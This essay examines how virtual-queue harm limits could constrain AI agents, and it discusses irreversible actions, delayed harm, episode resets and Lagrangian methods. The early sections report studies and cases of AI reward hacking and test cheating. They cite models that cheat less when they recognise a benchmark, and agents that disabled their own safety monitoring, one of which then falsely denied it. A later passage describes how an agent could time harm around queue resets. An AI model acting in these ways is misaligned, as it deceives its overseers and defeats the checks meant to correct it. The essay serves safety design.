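Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluator METR, documents it in OpenAI's o3. METR first looked at runs with suspiciously high scores. In the task families where it found cheating, it then read every run and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. On other tasks, it used a second model to flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms, so even measuring how often a model cheats is difficult.

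A year later, METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Its estimate of what the model could do depended heavily on how it treated the runs in which it detected cheating.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These figures cannot simply replace u in the bound, because they come from scenarios designed to reveal cheating rather than from ordinary steps, and they do not measure how much harm each case did. They do show that the newest models can cheat much less than their contemporaries.

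Reinforcement learning itself may encourage cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained mainly by reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9% of cases and the other in 0.6%, though their training also differed in other ways. Making the test environment harder to exploit cut cheating by 87.7% without reducing success at the tasks, so better security around the score is probably the way to reduce u that sacrifices the least task success. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones.

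A low cheating rate in tests may not carry over to real use. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models in 21 games and found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small and tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment, but in only 7% when the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark. A company that relied on tests the model could easily recognise could therefore underestimate the cheating rate about fivefold.

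In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

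Whatever the motive, a queue that relied on such monitoring would stop receiving harm scores. If the system treats a missing score as zero harm, the queue shrinks by 0.001 per step and the agent becomes less cautious while nobody is monitoring it. The system should treat a missing score as harmful, and run the scoring program and the queue where the agent cannot change them. The drawbacks are that every ordinary outage slows the agent down and that people must maintain this part of the software themselves.

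### Actions that the agent cannot undo

The basic theorem assumes that the agent's choices do not affect its later options, but deleting a database does affect them. An override could send Neely's trapped robot home, but no override can restore a deleted database that has no backup.

When harm is irreversible, the total matters more than the average. Suppose the limit of 0.001 applies to the probability of an irreparable mistake at each step. An agent that exactly meets this limit has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without such a mistake and less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000.

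In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) make the same criticism of most learning theory. If the goal is only that average regret tends to zero, an agent may make arbitrarily severe mistakes along the way. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over the whole run. The agent never observes the probabilities, but it can ask a mentor what to do.

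They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. However, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both tend to zero if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations, and if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic rule, under which the agent follows its usual algorithm in situations close to ones it has asked about before and asks for help in all others.

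For a software agent, the practical equivalent is to require approval for actions that are hard to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read data, its draft labels put 115 in the least reversible class. The paper then applies an approval rule to recordings of 2,158 earlier runs. Of the successful attacks, 29 could be traced to a particular action, and the rule would have requested approval for that action every time. A simpler rule that asked before every change to data would have caught 18. The approval rule would also have made 1,904 requests in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 per run, and people who get that many requests may stop reading them carefully.

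Approval rules also help when an agent damages its own good work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that users had falsely accused of mistakes. Some of the agents then deleted or reversed correct work. Blocking such actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed them again reduced the damage by about 72%.

Relying on repair afterwards is riskier. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) offer any way to roll back an agent's actions, and methods for reversing outside effects such as payments are rarer still. Waghmare and Sufi also point out that restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work, and that deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it.

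### Conditions that change

The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of events never change. The company's agent, however, faces new software, new users and attackers who adapt to its behaviour. The bound on the average score still holds, because it does not depend on probabilities, but the queue may no longer stay short. Against an adversary, no learner can always match the best fixed policy that would have met the limit on average.

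Neely's 2026 algorithm for consecutive tasks adapts at the best possible rate, but it still needs about 1/ε² tasks after each change to reach an accuracy of ε. For an accuracy of 0.0001, a tenth of the company's harm limit, that means about 100 million tasks, ignoring constant factors. Task rewards and durations must also be bounded. Methods that take ever smaller learning steps can adapt far more slowly, and Neely notes that one of them has an infinite adaptation time.

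An earlier version of this work, *Adaptive Optimization for Stochastic Renewal Systems* (2024), handles limits on averages by putting a ceiling on each virtual queue. The ceiling prevents one bad period from restricting the agent for years. But any excess above the ceiling is not recorded, so the limits are approximately met only if the queue rarely gets close to it.

The agent is also vulnerable after a long harmless stretch, because the queue is then empty and the decision rule gives predicted harm no weight. An attacker could send a request that looks useful, and the agent would carry it out however harmful it predicted the result to be. Adding a constant q₀ to the queue in the decision rule prevents this. It has the same effect as subtracting (q₀/V) × harm from usefulness, so the theorem still applies to this adjusted measure. However, the agent gives up some useful work even when its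 average harm is well below the limit.

### Harm that shows late

Suppose the agent writes code with security flaws that cause an average harm of 0.01 per step, but attackers take 90 days to find them. At 10,000 steps a day, the agent causes 9,000 units of harm before the queue starts to grow, while the limit allows 900. Even a long queue would not help much, because the basic rule ignores later harm, as it did in the two-route task.

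The agent therefore needs an estimate of all the future harm an action may cause, like the one in Triple-Q's second table. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimates of future harm as a key cause of violations during training. Its method stores unsafe states the agent has visited and raises the estimated harm of states near them. In experiments, this greatly reduced violations with little loss of reward. But the method stores only dangers the agent has already encountered. To learn about a harm that takes 90 days to appear, the company must wait 90 days or find a way to simulate it.

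### No policy known to be safe

The theorem requires that some policy can meet the limit, and many of its extensions require a policy whose harm is strictly below it. Doing nothing is an obvious candidate. If it causes no harm, its slack δ is 0.001, the most any policy can have, since harm cannot be negative.

Such a small slack weakens the queue bound (B + VG)/δ, where G is the largest possible difference in usefulness. With B = 0.5, V = 50 and G = 1, the bound is 50,500. With a queue that long, the average score could still be twice the limit after 50 million steps. Neely's proof without the Slater condition avoids dividing by δ but still requires the limit to be achievable.

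Doing nothing may not be safe either. If the agent stops halfway through moving a database, the company may have no working copy. Plaut and colleagues note that two earlier methods with safety guarantees for CMDPs require a policy known to be strictly safe, reset the agent periodically, and let it observe its costs. The company's agent may have none of these.

One remedy is to design a safe stopping point into each task, for example by keeping the old database until the new one works. This takes time and storage, and someone has to do it for every kind of task. For physical systems, Du and Chan recommend a similar division of labour, in which a language model adjusts goals and constraints slowly while a fast controller with proven stability carries them out behind a safety filter. They also report that formal stability proofs for such combined systems are widely lacking. For most office work,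 nobody has a certified controller to put under the language model.

### Planning around a reset

Resetting the queues led the base stations in Jeong and colleagues' study to use too much energy early in each episode. An agent that plans ahead could also exploit the end of an episode.

Suppose the company's queue resets every midnight, after 10,000 steps, and the agent's training reward subtracts Q × harm at each step. If the agent does no harm all day, the queue is empty at the last step. A harm of 100 at that point incurs no penalty, and the reset removes it from the queue before it can increase the penalty for later harm. If this happens every day, harm averages 0.01 per step, ten times the limit. If harmful last steps were useful enough to earn more reward, training would reinforce them, whether or not the agent intended any of this.

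The simplest remedy is to carry the queue over from one day to the next. A harm of 100 would then take ten harmless days to clear from the queue, so one bad day could disrupt the following week's work. Hiding the queue from the agent would be less reliable, because an agent that knows the time can still learn when harm adds little penalty.

### Which problems Lagrangian methods share

Most of these problems come from the limit or the cost signal, so replacing the queue with a Lagrange multiplier does not solve them.

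| Problem | With a Lagrange multiplier |
|---|---|
| The average permits disasters | The same, since the usual limit on expected cost is also an average |
| Rare, enormous harms | The same. A run of 100,000 steps has a 90% chance of containing no one-in-a-million disaster, so the multiplier may never rise |
| Missed harm | The same. Average true harm exceeds the average score by u |
| Irreversible actions | Similar, although a policy trained on whole episodes can learn to avoid traps it has met |
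| Changing conditions | Worse if the multiplier is frozen, similar if it keeps updating |
| Harm that shows late | Milder within an episode, because the policy can learn to account for later costs, but the same once the episode has ended |
| No safe policy | The same. If no policy meets the limit, the multiplier keeps growing |
| Planning around resets | Mostly absent, because harm has the same price at every step of an episode |

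### Harms that suit a queue

An operator can implement a virtual queue in one line of code, without a model of the world. Anyone with a log of the scores can recompute the queue, and its length gives a bound on the average score. If the company's queue stands at 200 after a million steps, for instance, the average score so far is at most 0.0012, whatever kind of model the agent uses. The decision rule, unlike the queue, needs a prediction of each option's harm.

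For current agents, a queue suits harms that are frequent, small, measurable and reversible. If a harm is frequent, the queue reacts before it does much damage. If it is small, B is small too, and a few cautious steps make up for an excess. Reliable measurement keeps u low, and reversibility lets later caution compensate for earlier harm.

Spending on computing time meets these conditions well because the agent knows the price before it buys, and the supplier, not the agent, issues the bill. Suppose the agent can spend up to $1 per step, must average no more than $0.10 per step, and may always choose to spend nothing. If a dollar never buys more than one unit of usefulness and V is 20, the agent stops spending whenever the queue exceeds 20. Over any T steps it therefore spends at most $0.10 × T plus $21, even if prices and workloads change unpredictably. Preventing a single large payment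 to a fraudster would still require a separate limit.

A limit on the error rate can also work if someone finds and corrects the errors soon enough. Suppose an agent files 10,000 invoices a day with an error limit of 1%, and a daily check corrects the mistakes. If a faulty software update raises the error rate to 3%, the virtual queue grows by 200 a day until the agent switches to a slower method that checks each invoice twice. The same queue would not work for leaks of customer data, because fixing a leak the next day does not make the data private again.

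Engineers already use queues to manage the resources that language models consume. *Argus* (2025) schedules requests to language models with virtual queues and proves the usual B/V bound on the performance gap. *Splitwise* (2025) divides a model's computation between local devices and the cloud, and balances delay, energy use and accuracy. It lowers V as the queue grows, which is meant to give stability more weight. As printed, however, its reward multiplies the drift, rather than the cost, by V, so a lower V would give stability less weight. This mistake is easy to spot because the whole rule fits on one line.

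A queue could also reduce the burden of an approval rule. With a limit of one request per run, the rate of 1.6 that Waghmare and Sufi calculated would lengthen the queue by about 0.6 per run. The agent would then increasingly choose reversible methods that need no approval, such as moving a file to an archive instead of deleting it. The approval rule would have to stay outside the agent's control, because otherwise the agent could shorten the queue by skipping requests instead of avoiding irreversible actions.
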